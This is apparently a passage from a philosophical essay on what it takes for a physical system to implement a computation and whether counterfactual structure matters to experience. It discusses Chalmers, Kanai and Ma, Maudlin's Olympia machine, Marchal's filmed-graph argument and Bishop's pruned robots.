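The states 0, 1 and 2 have no internal structure, but the state of a brain or a computer has many parts that affect one another. Chalmers therefore introduces the *combinatorial-state automaton*, in which a state is a list of values, [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ], one for each part. The rule determines each part's next value from the previous values and the inputs. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate region for each part, and the rule must hold for every combination of values.

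We could build the counting machine from two switches, L and R. Both are off in state 0, only L is on in state 1, and both are on in state 2. If h is 1 for a hot reading and 0 for a cold one, the rule is

- L′ = h
- R′ = h × L

where L′ and R′ are the next values. So a hot reading always turns L on, and it turns R on only if L was on already. R is never on without L in normal use, but the rule covers this combination too. If someone turned R on by hand while L was off, the next hot reading would turn L on and R off.

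The strip of paper has no state like this, because a strip that ends in two "hot"s also ends in one. We could add a dial and let one of its positions stand for the missing combination, but L and R would then both depend on the same strip and dial instead of on separate regions.

A mind without senses also meets this condition. Someone who is blind, deaf and completely paralysed may receive no inputs, but each of their neurons would still respond differently if other neurons were in different states. The same is true of a brain cut off from its surroundings. On this view, a brain doesn't need live inputs to carry out a complex computation.

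The condition isn't quite strong enough, as Chalmers admits. A system could have three parts, each of which records the previous contents of all three, along with the input. The contents of any one part would then identify the whole previous state, so we could give that part whatever label the rule requires. Such a system would triple in size at every step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after a hundred steps. Chalmers therefore treats this as a problem about logical possibility rather than about machines anyone could build.

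Mallah, in *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations*, shows that the problem also arises for small systems, such as a scale. If we place any combination of objects weighing 1, 2, 4 and 8 grams on separate spots on the scale, we can work out from the total which objects are there. If we then label the totals 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 "prime" and the rest "not prime", the scale seems to test whether a four-digit binary number is prime. It has the required separate parts and gives the right result for every combination, but it only weighs the objects. The primality test is in the labels, just as the computation is in the mapping in the proof about alignment maps in neural networks.

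Mallah's solution is to require that a part's physical state reveal no more about the earlier values that produced it than its computational value does. The value "prime" narrows the number to six possibilities, but the pointer shows which one it is, so the scale doesn't qualify. The strip of paper fails too, because it shows every past reading. If R is on, its physical state shows that L was on before, but so does its computational value, so the two switches pass.

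Mallah finds this rule, and a companion rule about parts at the same moment, too strict in some cases and adds exceptions. Chalmers suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves the details open. *Computational Implementation* (2016) treats physical realisation as a basic concept, like causation or being a person, which we can explain without defining it in other terms. That may be right, but by itself it doesn't help much when people disagree about an unusual machine.

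### How much of the inside has to match

A *lookup table* lists the right output for every possible sequence of inputs. For runs of up to five readings, the counting machine's table needs 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 entries, each giving "alarm" or "no alarm". For runs of up to twenty, it needs more than two million. Unlike Putnam's rock, the table gives the right output even for runs that never happen, but it does so without ever adding one to a count.

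Chalmers was troubled that, on the simpler account of implementation, an infinite lookup table might be as conscious as a person. Running out of entries may not be a good reason to exclude finite tables, because human lives are finite too.

In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma distinguish two kinds of equivalence that give different verdicts on the table. The first considers only inputs and outputs. For a state p and a sequence of future inputs w, let b_p(w) be the output that the system would give after receiving w. States p and q are equivalent *at the boundary* if

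- b_p(w) = b_q(w) for every w.

We then merge equivalent states. A table that keeps track of its inputs is in different states after "hot" and after "cold, hot", but these count as one state because the same alarms would follow from both, whatever readings come next. If the table has no limit on its length, merging leaves three states, which correspond exactly to the machine's 0, 1 and 2. The table and the machine therefore give the same alarms for the same readings.

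Kanai and Ma had previously proposed this as a definition of functional states. They still regard it as a correct account of a system's outward behaviour, but they now think that consciousness may depend on internal mechanisms that it leaves out. Their second kind of equivalence also considers interventions and *readouts*, which are measurements of chosen parts. For an intervention a, future inputs ω and a set of parts J, let ρ(p)(a, ω, J) be the sequence of values those parts would then take, starting from p. States p and q are *mechanism-enriched* equivalent if

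- ρ(p)(a, ω, J) = ρ(q)(a, ω, J) for every admissible a, ω and J.

Their example is a program with two bits, x and y, and an input u. At each step x takes the old value of y, and y becomes 1 if the old x and u differ, and 0 otherwise. The output is x. If both bits start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0, 0, the output, including the starting value, is 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. If we force y to 0 after the first step, the output is 0 throughout.

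A lookup table gives the same output as the program for every sequence of inputs, but no part of it works as y does, so there is no part we could force to a chosen value in place of y. The table therefore doesn't match the program under internal interventions. A table whose parts did respond to those interventions in the right way would be a working copy of the program.

Kanai and Ma also consider an *unfolded* circuit, which has new parts for every step, so y₁, y₂ and y₃ are in different places and signals never loop back. To hold y at 0 for the whole run, we need to fix only one part of the original machine, but a different part of the circuit at every step. Kanai and Ma conclude that the machine and the circuit have different mechanisms. This is less convincing than the case of the table, because we could pair the single intervention on the machine with the whole set of interventions on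 the circuit, so the conclusion depends on which interventions are admissible. They say that the system's own physical organisation determines this, and leave open whether the loop matters to consciousness.

They also require the states to belong to the system itself, not to an observer's code. Physical causes within the system must produce the transitions, and interventions must change the states in lawful ways. The current state, intervention and input must together determine the next state, and renaming the states must make no difference. Each distinction between states must also affect what the system does. The strip of paper seems to fail this last requirement, because the alarm would work just as well without it.

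Kanai and Ma count two systems as having the same organisation if their states, inputs, interventions and readouts can be paired so that everything corresponds. They prove that if a conscious property depends only on this organisation, any two such systems share it, and they note that this follows almost immediately from the definitions. The theorem doesn't establish that consciousness depends only on such organisation, or determine the scale at which to describe a system. A system may have several sets of states that meet the conditions at different scales.

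Under these definitions, the live run and the re-run on recorded inputs match because both run the same program. A plain state playback doesn't match even at the boundary, since its inputs have no effect on it. The guarded playback would respond correctly to changes, but only because of its standby copy. Maudlin argues that unused machinery of this kind cannot matter to experience.

### Whether computing requires representing

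Even with strict conditions on implementation, one device can implement more than one computation. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) describes an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts if both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for "true", the gate computes "and". If 0 volts stands for "true", it computes "or", because its output is 0 volts whenever at least one input is 0 volts.

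If we connect the gate to thermometers in two rooms, and each gives 5 volts when its room is hot, an output of 5 volts means that both rooms are hot. If we connect the same gate to thermometers that give 0 volts when their rooms are hot, an output of 0 volts means that at least one room is hot.

Chalmers accepts that a system can implement several computations at once. This doesn't make implementation trivial, because which computations a system implements is still a matter of fact, and very few systems implement any particular complex computation. But it raises the question of which computation the system is performing.

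On the *semantic view*, whether a physical process counts as a computation depends on what the system's states represent. Mark Sprevak describes this view as the claim that computation "essentially involves representational content". *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (Shagrir 2018) allows that physical structure may settle which automata a system implements without any reference to meaning, but argues that content is still needed to determine which of those automata counts as its computation.

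The main alternative is the *mechanistic view*, whose best-known defender is Piccinini. On his account, a computing system is a mechanism with the function of processing *medium-independent* states according to a rule. The rule concerns only the differences between states, so it could apply to voltages or gear positions. The states needn't represent anything. *Does Computation Require Representation?* cites a digital computer that puts meaningless strings of letters in alphabetical order. A defender of the semantic view could reply that the computer's states still stand for letters, even if the strings mean nothing.

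Maley (2023) raises a different objection in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*. The mechanistic account counts too many things as computing on one reading of medium independence, and excludes supposed natural computations, such as those of neurons, on the other.

Critics of the semantic view can respond to the gate example in two ways. First, they can say that the gate computes neither "and" nor "or", only the pattern of voltages underlying both. Shagrir replies that this may undermine the idea that different systems can perform the same computation. For instance, two calculators that use opposite voltages for 0 and 1 seem to do the same addition, but their voltage patterns differ. Second, critics can say that the gate's surroundings determine what it computes, perhaps through what its output controls, without appealing to content. Shagrir agrees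 that something outside the device matters, but thinks content explains this better than the alternatives.

Kanai and Ma's condition about renaming supports treating the two descriptions of the gate as different names for one structure, but renaming doesn't cover every case. Shagrir also considers devices with three stable levels. In one such device, the output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middling otherwise. The device computes "and" if we count only "high" as true, and "or" if we count "middling" as true as well. These descriptions group the physical states differently, so they differ in more than names.

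### Computation and the past

If content depends on the past, the semantic view makes computation depend on the past too. Two creatures might contain physically identical three-level devices. In one, evolution has given only the high level the function of indicating danger, while in the other the middle level has that function as well. On a historical theory of content, the first device computes "and" and the second computes "or", even though both would respond identically to any intervention.

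Shagrir says that when a system's internal states have no content, its computational identity is "truly" indeterminate. If historical theories are right that Swampman's states have no content, he would implement every automaton that Davidson did, but there might be no fact about which of them he was computing.

This creates a difficulty for computational functionalists. If experience depends on what a system computes in Shagrir's sense, and content depends on history, then two physical duplicates could have different experiences because their pasts differ. On the semantic view, we also can't explain a state's content entirely by what the system computes, because the computation already depends on that content. Piccinini similarly objects that the view endangers attempts to explain the mind in natural terms.

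The mechanistic view requires a computing system to have a function, so it may make computation depend on history even though it doesn't make computation depend on content. If functions come only from selection, learning or design, then the lightning-made counting machine computes nothing, however well its alarm works. On Piccinini's account of functions, the past matters only if it helps determine which contributions to an organism's goals are regular.

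Computational functionalists can avoid both kinds of dependence by basing experience on implementation in Chalmers's sense, which requires neither content nor function. They must then accept that a system that implements two mind-producing automata would have two minds, as Chalmers does for a computer that runs two sufficiently complex programs at once. Under his conditions, the lightning-made machine implements the counting program as soon as the machine exists, but a state playback made from Monday's recording doesn't, even though the program produced every state the playback shows.

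## Maudlin's argument that unused machinery cannot matter to experience

Adding a standby copy to a state playback arguably makes the playback implement the program, even if the standby never moves. If implementing the right program is enough for experience, then connecting motionless machinery could produce pain in a process that otherwise had no experience. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argued that every computational theory of consciousness has this consequence, and that the consequence can't be right.

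Maudlin asks how little a machine could do while still running a program that produces experience, or, in his words, "What is the laziest machine that can be conscious?" Critics of computational functionalism sometimes ask whether a computer made of windmills and old beer cans could really be in pain. Maudlin gives that question no weight, because he finds it just as mysterious that signals in neurons produce toothaches. He also doesn't object to a machine that takes one step every thousand years and lies in pieces in between. He doesn't need Putnam's claim about rocks either. Klein (2018) points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* that Maudlin assumes a counterfactual condition on implementation already excludes such cases.

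### Klara and Olympia

Maudlin's machines are *Turing machines*, which have internal states and work on a tape of symbols. For each combination of state and symbol, a table specifies what the machine writes, where it moves on the tape and which state it enters next. Suppose that, if running a program can ever produce a toothache, running a certain program on a certain tape does.

Klara is an ordinary machine that runs this program. It could be made of anything, but Maudlin imagines clockwork, perhaps as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each full or empty. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it and writes to it by filling or draining it.

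Olympia goes through the same run with much less activity. We can build it as follows.

1. Find out which trough Klara uses at each step of the run, and rearrange the troughs in that order. If Klara uses a trough twice, put a second trough at the later place and connect the two with a pipe, so that they always match.
2. Replace Klara with an armature, an arm that travels along the row from left to right. It carries a running hose. Where Klara would have drained a trough, the armature hits a rod that pulls out the plug. Where a trough should stay empty, a barrier keeps the water out.
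3. Put a float in each trough and latch it at the level the water will have when the armature arrives. The armature releases each latch as it passes, so a float moves only if its trough differs from the original run.
4. Make a copy of Klara for each step, set it to the state Klara was in at that step, and freeze it by wedging a block of wood between its gears. Make one more copy to carry on when the armature reaches the end.
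5. Connect each float by a chain to the block in the corresponding copy. If a float moves, it pulls out the block, the copy starts, and another chain stops the armature.

In a small version using the counting machine, a full trough represents a hot reading, an empty trough represents a cold one, and the armature rings a bell for the alarm.

| Trough | Float latched | What the armature does | State of the frozen copy |
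|---|---|---|---|
| 1, full | Up | Passes | 0 |
| 2, full | Up | Rings the bell | 1 |
| 3, empty | Down | Passes | 2 |
| 4, full | Up | Passes | 0 |
| 5, full | Up | Rings the bell | 1 |
| End of the row | No float | Starts the last copy | 2 |

If the third trough were full, its float would rise and start the copy frozen in state 2. That copy would read "hot", stay at 2 and sound the alarm, then do the same for the last two troughs, as the rule requires. In the actual run, no float moves and every copy stays frozen until the armature has finished.

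Maudlin needs so many copies because a single standby would have to follow the run to be ready, and then it wouldn't be idle. He counts Olympia as in a given state if a copy that has started is in that state, or if the armature is over a trough where Klara was in that state. This either-or definition resembles the labels on Putnam's rock, but Olympia would also respond correctly to any other tape. Maudlin rules out simpler tricks, such as counting a rock's first minute on a table as one state and its second minute as another. Every change of state in Olympia involves some physical movement.

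### Four claims that conflict

Maudlin's argument uses these claims:

- *Sufficiency*: any machine that runs the program on that tape has a toothache while it does so.
- *Necessity*: nothing has a toothache unless it carries out a nontrivial computation.
- *Supervenience*: two systems with the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences over that period.
- *Implementation*: a machine runs a program if it goes through the right states and would also have gone through the right states on other tapes.

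Maudlin names only the first three as premises and treats the last as part of what running a program means. Implementation implies that Olympia runs the program, and Sufficiency then implies that it has a toothache. If the copies of Klara are disconnected, the armature makes the same movements whatever is in the troughs, so the machine computes at most a constant function, one that gives the same output for every input. Necessity then implies that it has no toothache. But the physical activity is the same whether or not the copies are connected, so Supervenience implies that either both machines have a toothache or neither does.

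A small difference in activity remains, because the connected machine releases latches. We can remove this difference by cutting only the chains and leaving the latches and floats in place.

Maudlin expects his opponents to attack Supervenience. He supports it by pointing out that experiences happen at particular times, and that stimulating part of the brain can produce a pain or a visual experience. Since a pain exists only while someone feels it, he infers that whatever produces the pain must be active during that time, and that a motionless object with no influence on the rest of the system can't add or remove it.

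This claim is stronger than the claim that experience supervenes on the physical. Olympia with its chains and Olympia without them aren't physical duplicates, because their motionless parts are arranged differently. Someone could therefore reject Supervenience and still hold that physical duplicates always have the same experiences.

Another response keeps Supervenience but says that the activity itself differs, because different things would have happened in other circumstances. Maudlin answers with the example of a pinball table. If we remove some pins that the ball never goes near, the ball follows the same path, and a physicist would explain the path in the same way. A harder push might have sent the ball into the area where the pins were, so removing them changes what would have happened but not the ball's actual motion.

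### The second block and the rusty chain

Removing a vast number of clockwork machines might seem a big change, so Maudlin also describes much smaller ones. Suppose Olympia runs with everything connected and has a toothache. Before the next run, someone hangs a thin piece of metal between the gears of each frozen copy. If a block came out now, the gears would turn slightly and jam. Olympia would no longer respond correctly to other tapes, so the second run should be painless, even though the metal never touches anything.

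Or suppose the chains rust slowly over many runs until they become too weak to pull out a block. Nothing else about the machine changes at that moment, but the toothaches stop.

A computational functionalist could reply that the metal doesn't need to influence the armature. If having a toothache just is running a program, the toothache could depend on the metal the way being the tallest person in a room depends on who else is there. The reply is coherent, but it is hard to accept about pain, which seems to be a matter of what is happening to the one who feels it.

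The same difficulty arises for brains. Suppose neuroscientists record every neuron in someone's brain during two periods and find exactly the same pattern of firing. They would conclude that the person had the same experience both times. But if a connection between two neurons that took no part in the activity had broken before the second period, the brain would have lost some of its dispositions. Maudlin says a computational functionalist would have to allow that the person might have been conscious only during the first period.

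He adds that functionalists rely on similar judgements. They ask us to imagine replacing a person's neurons one by one with silicon parts that send the same signals, and expect us to agree that the mind would survive. If a piece of metal that touches nothing can end a toothache, it is hard to be confident about what replacing every neuron would do.

Maudlin's argument doesn't count against a silicon brain, or even one made of water pipes, because in both cases the parts still act on one another. The problem arises for views on which a merely counterfactual connection is enough to make a difference to experience. A slack chain carries information from a trough to a frozen copy, in roughly Dretske's sense, because it would have moved if the water level had been different. A rusted chain carries none, even though neither chain does anything on the actual run.

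### Marchal's film

Bruno Marchal had published a related argument in French in 1988. Standish presents this *filmed-graph* argument, also called the movie graph argument, in roughly these steps:

1. A conscious computation runs on a network of artificial neurons in a glass plate. The neurons signal to one another with light.
2. A camera films the network.
3. Someone cuts some of the links and projects the film onto the plate, so that light from the projector excites the neurons as if they were still connected.
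4. The neurons go through the same states as before, but the plate now has no effect on what happens, so we can remove it and leave only the projected film.
5. The light no longer has any effect either, so we can switch it off and leave the film moving through the projector.
6. Motion is relative, so a moving film and a still observer are equivalent to a still film and a moving observer.
7. So if experience depends only on physical activity, the film is conscious if and only if an observer is moving relative to it, which is absurd.

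Step 6 brings in an observer, which is doubtful because the film moves relative to the projector whether or not anyone is there. But a film running through a dark projector is already unlikely to experience a toothache, so the argument could end at step 5.

Step 3 is the weakest because it assumes that the experience survives when the projector replaces the links. A neuron now fires because of the film, and would fire whatever its neighbours did. A computational functionalist can say that the plate stops carrying out the computation here, and that the experience stops too. To answer this, Marchal would need something like the frozen copies of Klara, which would restore the missing counterfactual dependence while remaining inactive.

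Maudlin makes the same point about a story by Arnold Zuboff, in which someone cuts the connections in a brain and attaches an "impulse cartridge" to each neuron to make it fire at the right time. The neurons still fire in the same pattern, but the brain no longer runs the same program.

Standish objects that the film exists because a conscious process once took place, and that replaying it doesn't produce the experience again at a new time and place. On this view, only Monday's run has the experience, even if Friday's playback goes through the same states. This avoids the absurd conclusion, but it makes experience depend on more than present activity. A defender would therefore have to give up Supervenience and explain why an original process can have an experience that a later one can't.

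### Accepting experience in the armature

The replies to Maudlin reject different claims. Hardcastle (1993), in *Conscious Computations*, argues in effect against Necessity, at least for single experiences. She imagines a machine that multiplies numbers represented by water levels, with an empty tank for zero. If one of the two numbers always happens to be zero, the machine only has to empty tanks, which a simple arm can do by knocking out plugs. We could add floats and spare machinery to handle other numbers. The machine isn't running a multiplication program without these extra parts, yet they never move on the actual inputs. Reasoning like Maudlin's would therefore rule out any computational theory of multiplication, which is hard to believe.

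Hardcastle argues that Maudlin doesn't distinguish running a program from performing a particular calculation. The calculation supervenes on what happens at the time, but running the program also depends on what the machine would do with other inputs. Similarly, she thinks having a certain experience supervenes on present activity, while being a conscious system requires being able to have other experiences in other circumstances. On her view, then, the armature has a toothache but isn't a conscious system.

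She accepts the implication that if the wind blew the leaves in her garden into an arrangement that mimicked the state of her brain when she woke up, the leaves would briefly have had her experience. This is a large concession for a computational functionalist, because the program would no longer explain why there is a toothache, only why we call the whole system conscious.

The comparison with multiplication also has limits, because whether something hurts isn't usually a question of how to classify an event. When a machine empties a tank, it seems to make little difference whether we call this multiplying by zero or computing a constant function, so we can let the answer depend on the spare machinery.

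### Denying that Olympia runs the program

Several philosophers reject Implementation instead. In *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, Barnes (1991) argues that a process is a computation only if its input is an active cause of what happens. Klara meets this condition because the water levels help determine how its gears move. Olympia doesn't, because the armature moves along the row the same way whatever the troughs contain, until a float stops it. If Olympia isn't computing, a computational functionalist can deny that it has a toothache, with or without the frozen copies. By the same test, a live run and a re-run on recorded inputs are computations, but a state playback and a guarded playback aren't.

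Hardcastle finds it odd to say that the armature ignores its input, since what it does at each trough depends on whether a rod or barrier is there. But Olympia's builder placed the rods and barriers to reproduce Klara's results, so they aren't the data on the tape.

Barnes's condition needs a definition of "active". When the armature releases a latch on a full trough, the water holds up the float. Without the water, the float would fall and stop the armature. So the water is part of the reason the armature keeps moving, and Barnes has to exclude this kind of contribution. An empty trough is also an input, but even in Klara it's harder to say how missing water actively causes anything.

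Maudlin could accept most of this. He concludes that the activity in a system has to support its counterfactuals directly, and that a theory of mind needs both computational and causal structure. He treats the causal structure as an addition to computation, whereas Barnes treats it as part of computation. They disagree partly about what the word "computation" means, but the disagreement affects what a computational functionalist can claim. If computation requires active causes, then having the right dispositions isn't enough to run a program, and it is harder to tell what a machine is computing.

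In 2008 Colin Klein rejected Implementation because it requires too much. He proposed instead that computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. On this theory, a machine can implement a program for some inputs and not others, much as a calculator with a broken 7 key can still add 2 and 3. So a broken connection that the brain isn't using makes no difference to its present computation, and neither does Maudlin's piece of metal. But the theory needs to explain why the armature isn't also implementing the program for its one tape. The natural answer is that the moving parts must have the right dispositions, as Klara's gears do and the armature doesn't. The theory must then specify which dispositions are the right ones without again making implementation depend on every case that doesn't arise.

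Klein (2015), in *Olympia and Other O-Machines*, replies instead that Olympia does compute, but not as an ordinary Turing machine does. Alan Turing also described *O-machines*, or oracle machines, which get some of their answers from a device whose workings the theory leaves unspecified. Klein classifies any machine that merely reproduces a fixed series of changes as an O-machine, even if it would have behaved like a Turing machine in other circumstances. He identifies a machine's basic operations by where we can intervene on it. If we change Klara's state at one step, the machine will work out the next state from the new one. While the armature is running, there is no such operation to change, because the results are already built into the row.

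If Klein is right, someone can believe that Turing machines can be conscious without believing that Olympia has a toothache. But experience would then depend on a machine's architecture as well as its table of states, which makes computational functionalism less abstract than Maudlin took it to be. Klein's distinction also has to allow for ordinary computers that look up some results in stored tables.

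Kanai and Ma propose that a part of a machine can contribute counterfactual structure only if it is *load-bearing*, meaning active in producing the present state. In their two-bit program, the register that stores y is load-bearing because the machine reads and writes it at every step. That register also determines what would have happened if y had been different, so the alternatives don't depend on idle parts. Kanai and Ma call Olympia's armature the idle component, but in Maudlin's machine the armature is active and the copies of Klara are idle. Their reply makes sense if we apply it to the copies.

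They say that idle parts fail their requirements on a system's own states. One requirement is that interventions change those states in lawful ways, but a frozen copy seems to meet it, since changing the water in a trough would reliably start the copy. So requiring a part to be active looks like an extra condition that needs its own defence.

Maudlin's problem also arises for active parts. Suppose a clockwork register moves between 0 and 1 throughout a run, and someone puts a wedge where it would jam the register only if it moved to 2. The wedge touches nothing, and the register is as active as before, but it has lost one of its dispositions. If that disposition mattered to experience, an idle object has again made a difference to experience. Otherwise, Kanai and Ma need to say which of an active part's dispositions do matter.

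### Looking beyond present activity

Standish considers a reply based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which alternative outcomes all occur, but in different universes. If the interpretation is true, there are universes in which Olympia's troughs have different contents and a copy of Klara starts. Standish says we could then no longer call the copies inert. The piece of metal would also affect what happens, because in some universes it would jam the gears.

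However, the copies remain still in the universe where the toothache is supposed to occur. The reply therefore requires activity in other universes to matter to an experience in this one, and how it could is no clearer than how a motionless piece of metal could. The reply still appeals to activity, but it drops the requirement that the activity behind a pain be causally connected.

Standish himself thinks the reply has a further problem. Marchal described the *universal dovetailer*, a program that runs every possible program a little at a time. It runs the first step of the first program, then the first step of the second, then the second step of the first, and so on. If computational functionalism is true and the universe could run enough of this program, every possible human experience would occur, whatever hardware it ran on. A multiverse would also produce all those experiences, so Standish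 treats it the same way. He concludes that the underlying matter would then explain nothing about what anyone observes, and that physics would follow from the properties of computation. The reply would then fail to reconcile computational functionalism with ordinary materialism, which was its purpose.

He also suggests that a computation can be conscious only if it takes input from surroundings that are not themselves computational. This proposal doesn't require other universes, and it implies that Sufficiency is false for a program that runs on a fixed tape. Standish points out that a dreaming brain still processes random noise from its own synapses, so he doesn't treat dreams as a counterexample. He doesn't explain why a random signal should help produce a pain when a fixed signal with the same values would not.

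*Integrated information theory*, an established theory of consciousness, ties experience to the causal powers of a system's physical parts. Campero and colleagues note that on this theory even inactive parts matter to experience, so its defenders can consistently reject Supervenience. A computational functionalist can't simply adopt the theory, though, because it implies that two systems can carry out the same computation and differ in consciousness.

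Anaesthetics may be some evidence for Supervenience. Campero and colleagues report Klein's point that an anaesthetic presumably works by stopping mechanisms that would otherwise have been active, rather than by disabling neurons that weren't going to fire anyway. If dispositions alone could affect consciousness, a drug that only disabled neurons that weren't going to fire should sometimes remove it.

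This evidence is suggestive but not very strong, because anaesthetics change both what the brain does and what it could do. Klein also notes that how inhaled anaesthetics work is still somewhat puzzling, especially since xenon, which is chemically inert, can remove consciousness at high concentrations. A better test would disable only neurons that were going to stay silent, leave all other activity unchanged, and check whether the person's experience changed. This would be difficult to run, because a person with the same brain activity would give the same report whether or not their experience had changed.

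### Meaning with the gears jammed

A computational functionalist might stop using the theory to explain experience and keep it for intelligence and meaning, which seem to depend more on dispositions. Maudlin thinks the same problem would arise there. Suppose that Olympia's run produces sentences instead of a toothache. The theory would imply that Olympia means something by the sentences if the gears are clear but nothing if the metal is in place, even though it produces them in the same way in both cases. Maudlin objects that the metal plays no part in causing the sentences, so it shouldn't matter to their meaning.

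But Supervenience gives him much less support here. Early in the paper, he allows that a newly formed replica of his brain might be unable to think that ice is made of water, even though it would have the same experiences. If content can depend on the past in this way, it doesn't depend only on present activity. On a historical theory, what Olympia's sentences mean depends on where the machine and its program came from, so the metal and the state of the chains need not affect it.

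On Fodor's later theory, only counterfactuals matter to content, so the metal might well make a difference to content. That is easier to accept about meaning than about pain. Someone in a dreamless sleep still believes that Paris is in France, and would say so if we woke them and asked, although they are not having any experience about Paris.

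## Removing the alternatives: pruned machines and recorded brain activity

Maudlin took a machine that does almost nothing and connected it to idle parts that would have let it do more. A similar difficulty arises if we start with a machine that runs the whole program and delete whatever the run doesn't use, or if we delete nothing but make sure that the machine couldn't have done anything else.

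### The robot and the red square

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues that once we fix a program's input, the clauses that the run leaves unused stop mattering and can be deleted. He was answering Chalmers's point that a rock doesn't implement a program, because nothing in the rock corresponds to those clauses. Bishop borrows an example from Turing, a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone applies a brake. If we know the brake will stay off, the wheel goes through its three positions in order. A car's mileage counter goes through the same sequence if we label its readings suitably.

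Now suppose that a robot, R1, has experiences because of the program that controls it. It faces a red square that never changes, and it keeps reporting the square's colour. Another robot, R2, goes through the same computational states, but only under a labelling like the one Putnam used for the rock. Bishop turns R1 into R2 gradually. Wherever R1's program branches, he deletes a path that this run doesn't take, and he repeats this until no branches are left. The argument is then:

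1. R1 has a bright experience of red.
2. If experience requires counterfactual correctness, R2 has no experience.
3. So the experience must fade or stop somewhere between R1 and R2.
4. But each robot differs from the one before it only by lacking a path that it never takes on this input.
5. It is implausible that losing such a path could change what the robot experiences.
6. So R2 has the same experience as R1, and experience doesn't require counterfactual correctness.

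If R2 has experiences, then practically every physical object does too. Bishop takes this as a reason to give up on explaining experience by what a system computes.

In the counting machine, for example, Monday's run uses three of the program's six clauses. We can remove the other three in two ways. We can leave nothing in their place, so that the machine halts if it reaches a case they covered, or we can make each transition happen regardless of the reading, which is closer to what Bishop describes.

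| State and reading | Full program | Halts on a mismatch | Ignores the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, hot | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, hot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, cold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, cold | 0 | Halts | 1 |
| 1, cold | 0 | Halts | 2 |
| 2, hot | 2 | Halts | 0 |

On Monday's readings, all three machines go through 1, 2, 0, 1, 2. The machine that doesn't use the reading goes through this sequence whatever the weather, so it is equivalent to the rotating dial.

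Even if step 5 is true, the argument may not reach R2. A fully pruned robot can still have a computer whose many parts act on one another, while a mileage counter has nothing comparable. Bishop treats them alike because they go through the same unbranching sequence of states. Chalmers introduced separate, interacting parts into his account of implementation to block this kind of comparison. So the argument works better as a challenge to the idea that unused paths matter than as a proof that rocks would have experiences.

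### Fading experience

Bishop modelled the series of robots on Chalmers's version of the argument that a person's mind would survive the gradual replacement of their neurons with silicon chips. Suppose the finished silicon brain had no experiences. Experience would then have to fade along the way, unless it vanished all at once at a single replacement. Halfway through, the person might look at a bright red apple and sincerely believe that they saw bright red, while having only a faint pink experience. Nothing would be wrong with their thinking, so such a large mistake would be very strange. Chalmers concluded that the experience wouldn't fade.

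Chalmers replies that this argument relies on the person's beliefs staying the same, while Bishop's deletions gradually destroy the robot's beliefs, because a system that can only go through one series of states doesn't believe anything. So no robot in the sequence is a clear thinker who is badly wrong about its own experience, and it wouldn't be strange for the experience to fade along with the beliefs.

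Bishop had tried to show that experience can't depend on sensitivity to input. Suppose that damage to R1's camera leaves a red square permanently in its image memory. R1 will now report red whatever is in front of it, as R2 does, but the damage shouldn't end its experience of red. Chalmers agrees, but says that experience depends on how the processes inside the system would respond to one another. The deletions change those responses, while the camera damage doesn't. He compares an ordinary human, a blind human and a humanoid programmed to go through a single series of brain states, and finds it most plausible that only the humanoid lacks experience.

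This is a good answer to the borrowed argument, but Bishop's step 5 doesn't depend on beliefs. It is hard to see how deleting a path that never does anything could dim an experience. Chalmers replies that it is hard to see how *any* physical property could affect experience. He thinks the connection is contingent, so we may as well accept that some of the relevant properties are dispositions. That is easier to accept for Chalmers, who thinks experience is something over and above the physical, than for someone who thinks a pain is simply a process in a brain or machine.

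Mallah defends counterfactual correctness differently, by denying that people would notice if their experience faded. Suppose we remove parts of a brain one at a time, without replacing them, and send the rest of the brain exactly the signals that the missing parts would have sent. The activity in the remaining parts doesn't change, so the person never makes a mental note of any change. But eventually only a few neurons are left, and they can't support a full human experience. So experience can shrink without the person noticing, and it might shrink in Bishop's robot too.

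This reply also undermines the argument about silicon chips, as Mallah accepts. If experience can fade unnoticed, it might fade as the chips go in. His example also differs from Bishop's, because the partial brain loses activity at every step, whereas the pruned robot keeps all the activity it had on this input. Mallah has shown that people could lose experience without noticing, but not that removing unused alternatives would make them lose it.

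Bishop also concluded that computational functionalists can't be physicalists. According to Ron Chrisley's summary in *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, a 2006 talk, Bishop reasoned that functionalists would have to say two states could feel different when they differ only in counterfactual properties, which are non-physical. Chrisley rejects this conclusion, and there is reason to doubt it at least in the robot's case. Each deleted path was a piece of program in the robot's memory, so each robot differs physically from the one before, although the difference has no effect on the run.

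Gary Bartlett's 2012 paper on computational theories of experience, "Between a Rock and a Hard Place", assessed Bishop's and Maudlin's arguments together. Bartlett found it very plausible that nothing computes unless it is sensitive to its inputs, since otherwise rocks and pails of water would compute too. This requirement conflicts with the intuitive idea that experience depends only on physical activity. Klein's 2008 theory of implementation tries to keep both, but Bartlett argued that it fails.

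### Stopping on a mismatch

A machine may not need to handle every alternative correctly. Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, considers a computer that "derails" when it gets the wrong input. It no longer carries out the original computation but a related one, which Mallah thinks may be enough for consciousness. By contrast, a machine that replays a movie of the right activity, without checking for a mismatch at every step, implements nothing interesting and can't be conscious.

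He supports this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell changes according to the states of its neighbours. We could build one from a tangled heap of switches and wires with no visible grid. Only the causal relations between the switches would show which cells are neighbours. If unconnected switches happened to flip at random in the same pattern for a while, they surely wouldn't be carrying out that computation, so activity alone isn't enough for computation.

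In the table, the machine that halts would count as carrying out a related computation, but the machine that ignores the reading would not. By the same reasoning, Bishop's robot could keep its experience if each deleted path left a halt in its place, but not if the deletions made it ignore its camera. Yet both versions of the robot would do the same things in front of the same red square. The difference is that the first would have stopped if its input had led to a deleted path, and Bishop says that this sort of difference can't matter.

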